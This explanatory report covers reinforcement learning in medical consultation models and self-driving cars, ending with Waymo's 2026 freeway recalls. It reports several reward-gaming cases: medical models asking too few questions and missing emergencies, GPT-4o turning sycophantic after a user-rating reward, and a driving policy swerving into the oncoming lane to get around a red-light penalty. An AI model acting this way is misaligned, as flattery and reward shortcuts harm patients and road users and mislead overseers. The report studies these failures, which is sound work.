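In the pain task, the ideal interviewer asks 3.9 questions on average. MedGemma asked 2.5 before RL and 1.8 after outcome-only training, averaged over three training runs. Its average reward on new cases still rose, from 0.251 to 0.285. In one emergency, the ideal interviewer obtained four findings, chose emergency treatment and earned 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

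The average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so this is weak evidence of harm. The evidence that the model asked fewer questions is stronger, because it did so in all three runs.

The prescription task shows the same pattern in a model that had first learned by imitation. Outcome-only RL cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case and raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431. Part of this gain was a real improvement, since the imitation-trained model had asked too many questions in mild cases. But the average for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. (This was a single run with seven high-risk patients.)

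### Paying for useful questions

Murphy and Saenz then added a process reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about how ill the patient was:

training reward = score for the decision − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total reduction in uncertainty

They measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible condition. If a patient is equally likely to be mildly or severely ill, the entropy is 0.69. If an answer changes the odds to 90:10, the entropy drops by 0.37, to 0.33. With λ = 0.2, asking that question earns a reward of 0.07, more than twice the penalty for asking. With λ = 0.03, the reward is only 0.01, so the question is worth asking only if it improves the decision. Repeating a question earns no reward with either value of λ.

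They dropped the extra credit during testing, so a model couldn't score higher by collecting it. In the pain task, training with this credit gave an average reward of 0.313, compared with 0.285 for outcome-only training, although the ranges across runs overlap. The gain was clearest in the 35 moderate cases, where the share with at least one of 12 attempts close to the ideal score rose from 38% to 67%. This is a generous measure, because the other 11 attempts could all be poor. The model still asked only 2.1 questions per case.

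A stronger method trained the model separately to gather information and to make decisions. By the end of training, the model asked 5.0 questions per case, more than the ideal interviewer. At an earlier point in training, it had done much better on the two high-risk cases, but Murphy and Saenz chose that point using the test cases, and the advantage later disappeared. The share of mild cases with at least one near-ideal attempt fell from 48% to 4% because the model kept asking questions when it should have stopped.

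The anticoagulant task shows how much depends on λ:

| λ | Questions per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The ideal interviewer asks about 2.8 questions. With λ = 0.1 the model came close to that number but earned less than the models that usually asked only one. Asking the right number of questions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones or the model misuses the answers. The task also leaves little to gain, since the ideal interviewer beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that this credit has another weakness, since it rewards answers that reduce uncertainty even if they don't change the treatment.

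### Emergencies missing from the examples

Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the imitation data for the pain task to test whether RL could fill a gap left by imitation. The resulting model scored well on average but badly on high-risk patients, scoring −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients in a larger test set.

RL with credit for useful questions raised that figure to 0.092, so the model avoided some of its worst decisions. But it also became less capable of making the best ones. Before RL, at least one of its 12 attempts for each of the 14 patients was close to ideal. Afterwards, this was true for only two patients, or five with the separate training method.

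When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example from the imitation data, the model never chose emergency treatment, so RL had no successful attempt to reinforce. Adding the missing examples to that data is probably safer than relying on RL to discover the right response.

### Tests by other researchers

Outcome-only training doesn't always shorten consultations. Li and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to diagnose simulated patients, without penalizing it for asking questions. The model went from asking 1.46 questions per case to asking 2.25, and its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.7%. The shortcut in Murphy and Saenz's tasks therefore probably depends on the penalty for questions as well as on the outcome-only reward.

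Models can also ask too many questions when training doesn't penalize them for asking. *Ask or Answer* (2026) trained a model to respond to people who believed health misinformation. Without a penalty for questions, conversations averaged 5.83 turns and their quality collapsed. A moderate penalty shortened them to about three turns, and their quality was nearly the best achieved.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that the same reward can also produce different habits in different runs. Their model had to work out which product a shopper meant, and each question reduced its reward by 0.1. In four of five runs with GRPO, the model kept asking questions when it needed to. In the fifth, it stopped asking a second question partway through training, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. A developer who trained the model only once could easily miss this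 risk.

Li and colleagues' own method, PCQC, gives credit to individual questions. At selected points in a consultation, the model proposes four questions, and a simulated patient with access to the full case answers all of them. A second model then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. Training makes the model more likely to ask the questions that raise this probability more than the others do, including questions that the consultation never used. This reduces the exploration problem, because the model can learn from a question without building a whole consultation around it.

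PCQC reached 63.1% accuracy with 1.51 questions per case, a third fewer than GRPO. This supports Murphy and Saenz's argument for process rewards. However, the gain in accuracy varied from almost nothing on one set of cases to about six percentage points on two others. Li and colleagues also don't report results for emergencies separately.

Process rewards can go wrong too. *InfoPO* (2026), which studies assistants outside medicine, also rewards informative questions but limits that reward when final outcomes provide a clear signal. Generic open questions made up 31.2% of the most highly rewarded turns without the limit and 12.4% with it. *Doctor-R1* (2025) scores each turn for qualities such as medical reasoning and empathy, and then scores the diagnosis separately. Such scores depend on another model's judgement, which may be biased.

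The strongest evidence that RL can make questioning safer comes from Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train a Gemini model on simulated consultations of up to 60 messages. The model receives its reward only at the end of each consultation. Diagnosis counts for two-ninths of the main score, the treatment plan for three-ninths and history-taking for one-ninth, and dangerous errors incur penalties. A reward at the end can therefore encourage careful questioning if it also grades how the model reached its answer.

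Some of the simulated patients conceal important facts. One woman with swollen lips takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause such swelling, but she names it only if the model asks which drug she takes. With difficult patients like these, the trained model missed 31% fewer warning signs than the original model, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%.

Gemini models also played the patients and graded the training consultations, so all three roles could share the same blind spots. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases, so the gains are unlikely to have come only from matching the grader's preferences. Liévin and colleagues still call for trials with real patients.

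General-purpose models can also commit to an answer too soon. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five leading models on medical exam questions with the right answer removed. On one exam, the models still chose one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time. Instructions to be cautious reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. The study did not test whether RL had caused them.

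### When users supply the reward

Companies also use RL to tune general chatbots, which many people consult about their health. User ratings can be part of the reward, but a user may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

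The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

A change in weights alone could have this effect. Suppose a patient with a cold asks for confirmation that she needs antibiotics. A grader that checks accuracy gives an honest reply 0.7 and an agreeable one 0.5, while users give them 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.68 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the same scores give the agreeable reply the higher reward, 0.70 to 0.65.

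More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. That test favoured agreeable answers for the same reason the new reward did. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

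OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Medical advice is especially vulnerable to this problem because people usually rate an answer before they know whether it helped. For example, someone with chest pain may be grateful to hear that it is harmless, give the answer a thumbs-up, and have a heart attack hours later.

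OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. This adds a check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

### Agreement on medical questions

*EchoBench* (2025) tested models that interpret medical images by adding misleading suggestions to the questions. Most models had sycophancy rates above 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model, had a rate of 46%, and GPT-4.1 had 59%. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures don't show how often current models give in.

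A doctor should reconsider when a patient provides new information, so changing an answer isn't always a mistake. *MedPRESS* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that reduced this ambiguity by using simple pushback, such as "Are you sure?", which contains no new evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

These tests show that models give in to pressure, but not that user ratings caused it. Other parts of training may contribute. For example, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

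*EchoBench* tested three remedies, and all reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on questions that had no misleading suggestion. Teaching the model with a few examples worked best. Liévin and colleagues instead included manipulative patients in RL training, so the model could practise keeping to sound advice under pressure.

A remedy for sycophancy can also make a model change its advice too rarely. If a patient says she is allergic to penicillin, the model should change a prescription for it. A model that ignored everything patients said would not be sycophantic and could still answer ordinary exam questions accurately, so developers also need to test whether it changes its advice when the patient is right.

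## Learning to drive in simulation

A car is easier to simulate than a patient because engineers can describe steering and braking with a few equations, but the other people on the road are harder to simulate. Three experiments relied on simulation to very different degrees. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke et al., 2018) describes a car that the British company Wayve trained on a real road. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combined imitation of human drivers with RL in a simulator. This was a research project, and it doesn't show how Waymo trains the cars it puts on the road. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025), researchers at Apple used no human driving and trained a policy among copies of itself in a simulator called GIGAFLOW.

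| | Wayve | Waymo | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | stay in lane on 250 metres of private road | drive through ten-second scenes recorded in San Francisco | reach a series of goals in simulated towns |
| Experience | 11 attempts in 15 minutes | over 100,000 miles of recorded driving, plus practice in simulation | 1.6 billion km of simulated driving |
| Reward | forward speed, until the safety driver takes over | penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge | points for reaching goals, penalties for collisions, red lights and rough driving |
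| Tested in a real car | yes | no | no |

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Wayve's car was a two-seat electric Renault with one camera and a speed limit of 10 km/h. When it left its lane, the safety driver ended the attempt by taking over, then steered it back to the middle while the on-board computer updated the network. After only 195.5 metres of training, the car drove the whole 250-metre road without help. A car that only drove straight needed a takeover every 22.7 metres.

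The car learned so fast partly because the reward arrived at every moment, unlike the first points in Montezuma's Revenge. Kendall and colleagues had also used a simulator to choose the learning rate and other settings, and the 15 minutes don't include those trials. A second network helped by compressing each camera image into a short summary. Without it, the car needed 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and the safety driver still had to take over once in the test.

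The test left out most of what makes driving dangerous. The road had no junctions, and if another driver wanted to use it, the safety driver could end the attempt and remove it from the training. One run without help is also weak evidence of reliability, since a car that needed help every 100 metres on average would still complete 250 metres without it about 8% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because Kendall and colleagues reported the best result for each method.

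They also foresaw a problem with learning from takeovers. As the car improves, takeovers become rarer, so each kilometre teaches it less.

### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to travel to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. If the chance of a death is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a car with that rate, the chance of a run without a death falls to 5% when

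n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the same standard of proof would require about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the developer changes the policy, and an online learner changes its policy all the time.

Learning from deaths would be even slower than testing for them. At the fatality rate of human drivers, about three people would die in 275 million miles, and three examples are far too few to teach a network what to avoid.

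Milder crashes provide more data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of hired cars in San Francisco. By the same formula, a car would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to match the first rate, or 74,000 km to match the second. But a car that seldom has minor crashes may still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones, so a good record on minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths.

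### How small mistakes compound

Recorded human driving is plentiful, and a policy can copy it without endangering anyone. The trouble starts when the copy isn't perfect.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 0.1% of the situations in a human driver's records. If each mistake stayed isolated, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes over 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. But one mistake can carry the car towards the kerb, where the human never drove and the policy has no examples to copy. If it got every decision wrong after the first mistake, the average would be 4.9. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved an upper limit on this average, equal to the error rate times the square of the number of decisions. Here the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10, a hundred times the figure for isolated mistakes, and doubling the length of the drive would quadruple it.

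*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as a structural limitation of imitation learning, along with the cost of expert driving and the shortage of rare, critical events in the records.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out roughly like this:

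1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, sharing control with the expert.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every situation that came up.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own decisions lead to. If the policy makes mistakes in 0.1% of those situations, it averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 decisions, because that rate already includes mistakes that follow from earlier ones. DAgger doesn't guarantee such a low rate, because the network still has to be able to learn the expert's answers.

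In their tests, DAgger steered a car in a racing game better than earlier methods. On a public road, step 2 would let an unfinished policy drive into dangerous situations, and an expert who isn't holding the wheel may find it hard to say exactly how far to turn it. A simulator removes the danger, but an expert still has to label the correct steering.

*Closed-loop training* can replace the expert's labels with a score. The policy drives a simulated car, so it has to handle the results of its own mistakes. The score is the reward in RL, while in closed-loop imitation it depends on how closely the whole drive resembles human driving.

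### Waymo's hardest scenes

Lu and colleagues compared these approaches and a combination of imitation with Soft Actor-Critic. The combination trains one policy to copy the human drivers and to earn a simple reward:

reward = min(distance to nearest vehicle − 1, 0) + a similar penalty near or beyond the road edge

For example, the first term is −0.6 when the car is 0.4 metres from another car. The reward is 0, its maximum, when the car has more than a metre to spare on every side. The system learns the rest from recorded driving, including how to merge and when to give way.

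Most driving is uneventful, so the researchers trained a separate model to pick out the scenes where one of Waymo's existing planners was most likely to crash or nearly crash. All the methods did best overall when trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. Below, "failure" means a collision or a departure from the road.

| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
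|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination of imitation and a reward failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, but across all scenes it did no better. This fits the idea that imitation is enough where examples are plentiful and that a reward helps where they are scarce.

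As the last column shows, RL alone covered only 71% of the human's distance, and the combination also fell short, so some of its safety may come from driving less. The reward does not encourage the car to move, because a car parked in a safe place would earn the maximum. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car travel much further without a major loss of safety.

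The method for choosing hard scenes could also leave gaps in the training data. A scene that the existing planner handled well would be less likely to appear, even though it may be hard for the new policy.

Their simulator replayed the recorded movements of all other road users, whatever the learner did. If the learner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind doesn't react and can hit it. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Some of these collisions might not have happened on a real road, where the driver behind would have slowed down. Worse, a policy trained in such traffic can learn that braking early is dangerous.

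### 9,500 years among copies

GIGAFLOW's traffic does react. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian, with up to 150 agents in each simulated world. This is *self-play*, the method used to train the strongest Go programs. *TerraZero* (2026), on another self-play simulator, points out that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

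If all the copies behaved identically, each would learn to expect perfect cooperation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore gave every road user its own random weights for the parts of the reward. Some put little weight on red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The copies can't see one another's weights, so each has to be ready for careless drivers.

The system simulated 9,500 years of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics chips. At an estimated price of less than $5 per million km, the whole run would have cost no more than $8,000. The system saved computation by discarding up to 80% of the data, mostly ordinary driving whose results the network had already predicted well. It still mastered many skills only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km, but self-play made experience cheap enough that this inefficiency hardly mattered.

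The policy beat the best earlier results on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on real traffic. The developers examined each collision and judged that their policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a car controlled by the benchmark drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

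They report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the human distance between police-reported crashes. In the simulation, every driver was a copy of the policy with its weights set for safety, and the random disturbances to the cars' movements had been reduced. The result shows that these copies rarely have incidents with one another, but it can't show how they would drive among people.

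### Conventions that people don't share

Suppose the copies learn that a car on the main road slows down for one pulling out of a side street. They would never collide, and testing the policy with more copies would reveal no problem. But on a real road, the car pulls out and the human driver on the main road doesn't slow down. The policy and its test share a mistake, much like a sepsis policy and the hospital charts that researchers use to evaluate it.

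*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a similar result, using GIGAFLOW's general approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. It tested 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the side road's yield line changed the behaviour in only one scene.

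The policy received no reward for obeying those lines, because Sisask and colleagues couldn't find a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of scenes.

The two Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100 on the main CARLA benchmark, where GIGAFLOW scores 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size, were trained on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, and hadn't been trained on CARLA's maps, so this isn't a failed replication. But the scores suggest that GIGAFLOW's results depend on details or a scale that other researchers can't easily match.

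One remedy is to mix in some real driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty that grew as its choices moved away from those of the imitator. They tested it both with copies of itself and among replayed human traffic:

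| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions it caused in human traffic | Drives off the road in human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The car trained only by self-play appeared safer among copies of itself than among human drivers, as one would expect if it had learned conventions that people don't share. Adding half an hour of human driving data to its training cut the collisions it caused by two-thirds, though the car left the road more often. These are the developers' own results, and the human traffic was again a replay that couldn't react. The half-hour figure also doesn't count the recorded maps and starting positions, which came from Waymo's much larger dataset.

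*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a large model of human driving to reward the learner for human-like behaviour. *TerraZero* objects that running such a large model takes a lot of computation, and that an earlier method of the 30-minute kind ties the policy to what the recorded drivers did. This could make the policy worse in emergencies, which the recordings seldom contain, but a car does need to act like human drivers when settling who goes first in everyday traffic.

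### Rewards that put a crash above staying parked

Even with perfect simulated traffic, a policy can learn the wrong behavior from its reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

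A second test asks how often a car may crash before the reward rates it no better than a parked one. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

p × (total for a successful trip) + (1 − p) × (total for a crash) = total for staying parked

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 20 for a crash, and earns 0 if it stays parked. A completed ten-kilometre trip scores 10 and a crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15, so the car breaks even if it completes 60% of its trips. Six completed trips and four crashes cover 80 km, or 20 km per crash. Any car that crashes less often than that scores higher than one that stays parked. The penalty would have to be 829,000 points for the break-even crash rate to match that of American drivers, who average 829,000 km between police-reported crashes.

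Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on all nine rewards. Under the strictest reward, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, based on their rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate.

Newer rewards can be just as lenient. At the strictest settings in the Tartu project, a crash at 36 km/h loses 2 points and each waypoint earns 0.25. Eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, make up for the crash if we ignore the smaller terms. The policies still avoided most collisions, because a crash also ended the run and with it the chance to earn more points. A lenient reward does the most damage when caution means giving up a lot of reward, for example when a car has to choose between a long wait and a risky gap.

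One reason for designers to keep crash penalties low is that a beginning agent crashes constantly, and with a huge penalty it may learn to stand still and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving gets better.

A reward can also contain a loophole. In the Tartu simulator, a car lost points if it crossed a red stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, go around the line and continue through the red light. Because this earned more than waiting, more practice in the same simulator would only have reinforced it. Sisask and colleagues found this behavior in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected on CARLA, and they propose an extra penalty for being in the junction while the light is red.

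### Safety limits and human takeovers

Instead of guessing the right penalty, a designer can state how many crashes are acceptable. In *constrained RL*, the learner maximises its reward subject to a limit d on some measured cost, such as collisions per 100,000 km. A common method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts λ after every round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

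Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 100,000 km, the policy has 5, and the step size η is 10. The penalty λ rises by 40 points and keeps rising until the policy meets the limit. If the policy does better than the limit, λ falls and the car can drive less timidly.

This deals with the problem that Knox and colleagues found, but the limit applies only to what the designer measures. A limit on crossing red lines would have left the Tartu loophole open. The limit also applies to the average, so a policy could meet it and still be dangerous at one type of junction. The learner can also exceed it during training. Estimating how often a rare event such as a crash happens takes a lot of driving. GIGAFLOW simulates 7.2 million km an hour, enough for a policy with the human crash rate to have about nine crashes, but these would be crashes with simulated drivers.

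Lu and colleagues left explicit safety constraints to future work. They also mention a separate layer of fixed rules that can override the learned policy. Such a layer doesn't depend on the reward, but it works only in situations its designers anticipated.

A human takeover prevents harm while the car is learning and marks the moment when something seemed wrong. In Wayve's simulator, ending attempts before the car was in serious trouble produced a better policy. But after a takeover, no one can see what would have happened without it. The same is true when hospital staff act on an alert. A nervous safety driver may stop many manoeuvres that would have ended well. Knox and colleagues note that miles per takeover is a poor measure of safety because frequent takeovers lower that number while preventing collisions.

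### Checking the simulator

Each kind of simulated traffic has a flaw. Replayed recordings of human drivers don't react to the car being tested. Cars that follow fixed rules do react, but more mechanically than people, and copies of the policy drive the way it does. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore tested their policies with all three. A policy that does well with only one kind has probably learned the quirks of that simulator.

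Researchers can also compare simulated behaviour with recordings of real traffic. On Waymo's benchmark for this, GIGAFLOW's policy scored 0.62 for realism, higher than several methods that learned from human data. Such a score mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how well a simulation reproduces people's behaviour in the second before a crash.

The simulated car needs checking as well as the policy that drives it. In early runs, the Tartu policies took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. They also made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy commanded, and the policy had no information about the size of the change. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently. Such variation prepares a policy for the kinds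 of error the designers expected, but it doesn't help them find others.

The simulator gives all these self-play policies the positions and speeds of nearby road users, while a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries to close that gap with a version of DAgger for models that drive from images. It claims, based on benchmarks, that driving learned in simulation carries over to real-world images after light adaptation. Sisask and colleagues, who want to put their policy on the streets of Tartu, say that it still collides and leaves the road too often. They also plan to train it with hidden objects and faulty detections, since so far it has learned to drive with perfect knowledge of every vehicle it needed to see.

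## Waymo's training loops and the 2026 freeway closures

Waymo's driverless cars make more than half a million passenger trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo outlines its training methods in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*.

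### Two loops and one foundation model

Waymo's training uses a *driver* that plans the car's path, a *simulator* that generates traffic and sensor readings, and a *critic* that judges the driving. Waymo makes all three by adapting one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, which combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It then trains smaller networks to imitate the adapted versions, which are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

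In the inner loop, RL trains the driver in the simulator, and the critic helps supply the rewards. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, unlike the traffic in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

The outer loop starts from real trips:

1. The critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did.
3. The driver trains on those alternatives.
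4. The simulator tests the new driver, and the critic checks that the fixes work.
5. If the new driver also passes Waymo's safety review, it goes on the road, where it produces the next recordings.

Like DAgger, the outer loop trains the driver on situations that its own decisions led to. But software does much of the judging instead of a human expert, which lets Waymo review millions of miles a week.

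### How all three could miss the same thing

Waymo's driver, simulator and critic come from one foundation model, so they could all miss the same problem. This concern is inferred from the design rather than from evidence about Waymo's cars.

Suppose road workers close a lane with cones spaced further apart than usual, and the foundation model represents them as stray objects, so the driver steers between them. The critic relies on a similar representation and may score this as a good swerve around debris, in which case the event never enters the training data as a mistake. If the simulator also treats the space behind the cones as open road, the next version of the driver will pass its tests with the same fault. A sepsis policy can likewise pass a test on charts that have the same gaps as its training data.

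As a hypothetical example, suppose the driver gets one closure in 1,000 wrong and the critic misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are independent, the critic will miss a mistake at one closure in 100,000. If half of the driver's mistakes come from a fault that the critic shares, that rate rises to about one closure in 2,000.

Networks with a common origin can still make different mistakes after training for different jobs. The critic may also have an advantage because it examines a finished recording, which can include strong clues that came too late for the driver, such as a police car giving chase after the car entered a closed lane. Waymo also collects feedback from passengers and local communities, which doesn't depend on the foundation model. To judge how serious the problem is, outsiders would need to know how often the driver and critic fail on the same scenes, and neither post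 gives that figure.

### Waymo's safeguards

Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". The critic only partly removes this risk, because it shares the driver's foundation model.

The cars also have a separate validation layer, which checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to stop the car from following it. This is a stronger safeguard, but it may not be fully independent. Waymo says the layer uses AI techniques, including RL, and the foundation model produces some of the signals for validating paths. A rule against entering closed lanes works only if some part of the system has detected the closure.

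People make the final decision about a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria for judging whether a new version is ready, and a steering committee and a Safety Board that oversee the process. Waymo says no single measure is enough to judge safety. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", so a version can meet it and still make mistakes.

Waymo uses these safeguards to argue against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

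### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The events up to June in the table come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The dates of the autumn incidents come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), in which the car news site AutoSpies describes a later filing.

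| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
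| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more occur |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

This kind of recall is a formal notice of a defect, which Waymo usually fixes with a software update while the cars stay in service. According to the June report, the cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The update was meant to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow the cars when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its procedures to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one.

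In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a car that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, while AutoSpies lists three incidents on 9 November, so it is unclear whether they describe the same event.

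According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

One of the two recalls filed on 19 November covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, and it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward and hit another vehicle. A human driver would usually remember the officer's signal. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic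 control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

### School buses

An earlier recall shows how an update to one part of the system can cause a fault in another. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove on too soon.

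According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove past to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the change.

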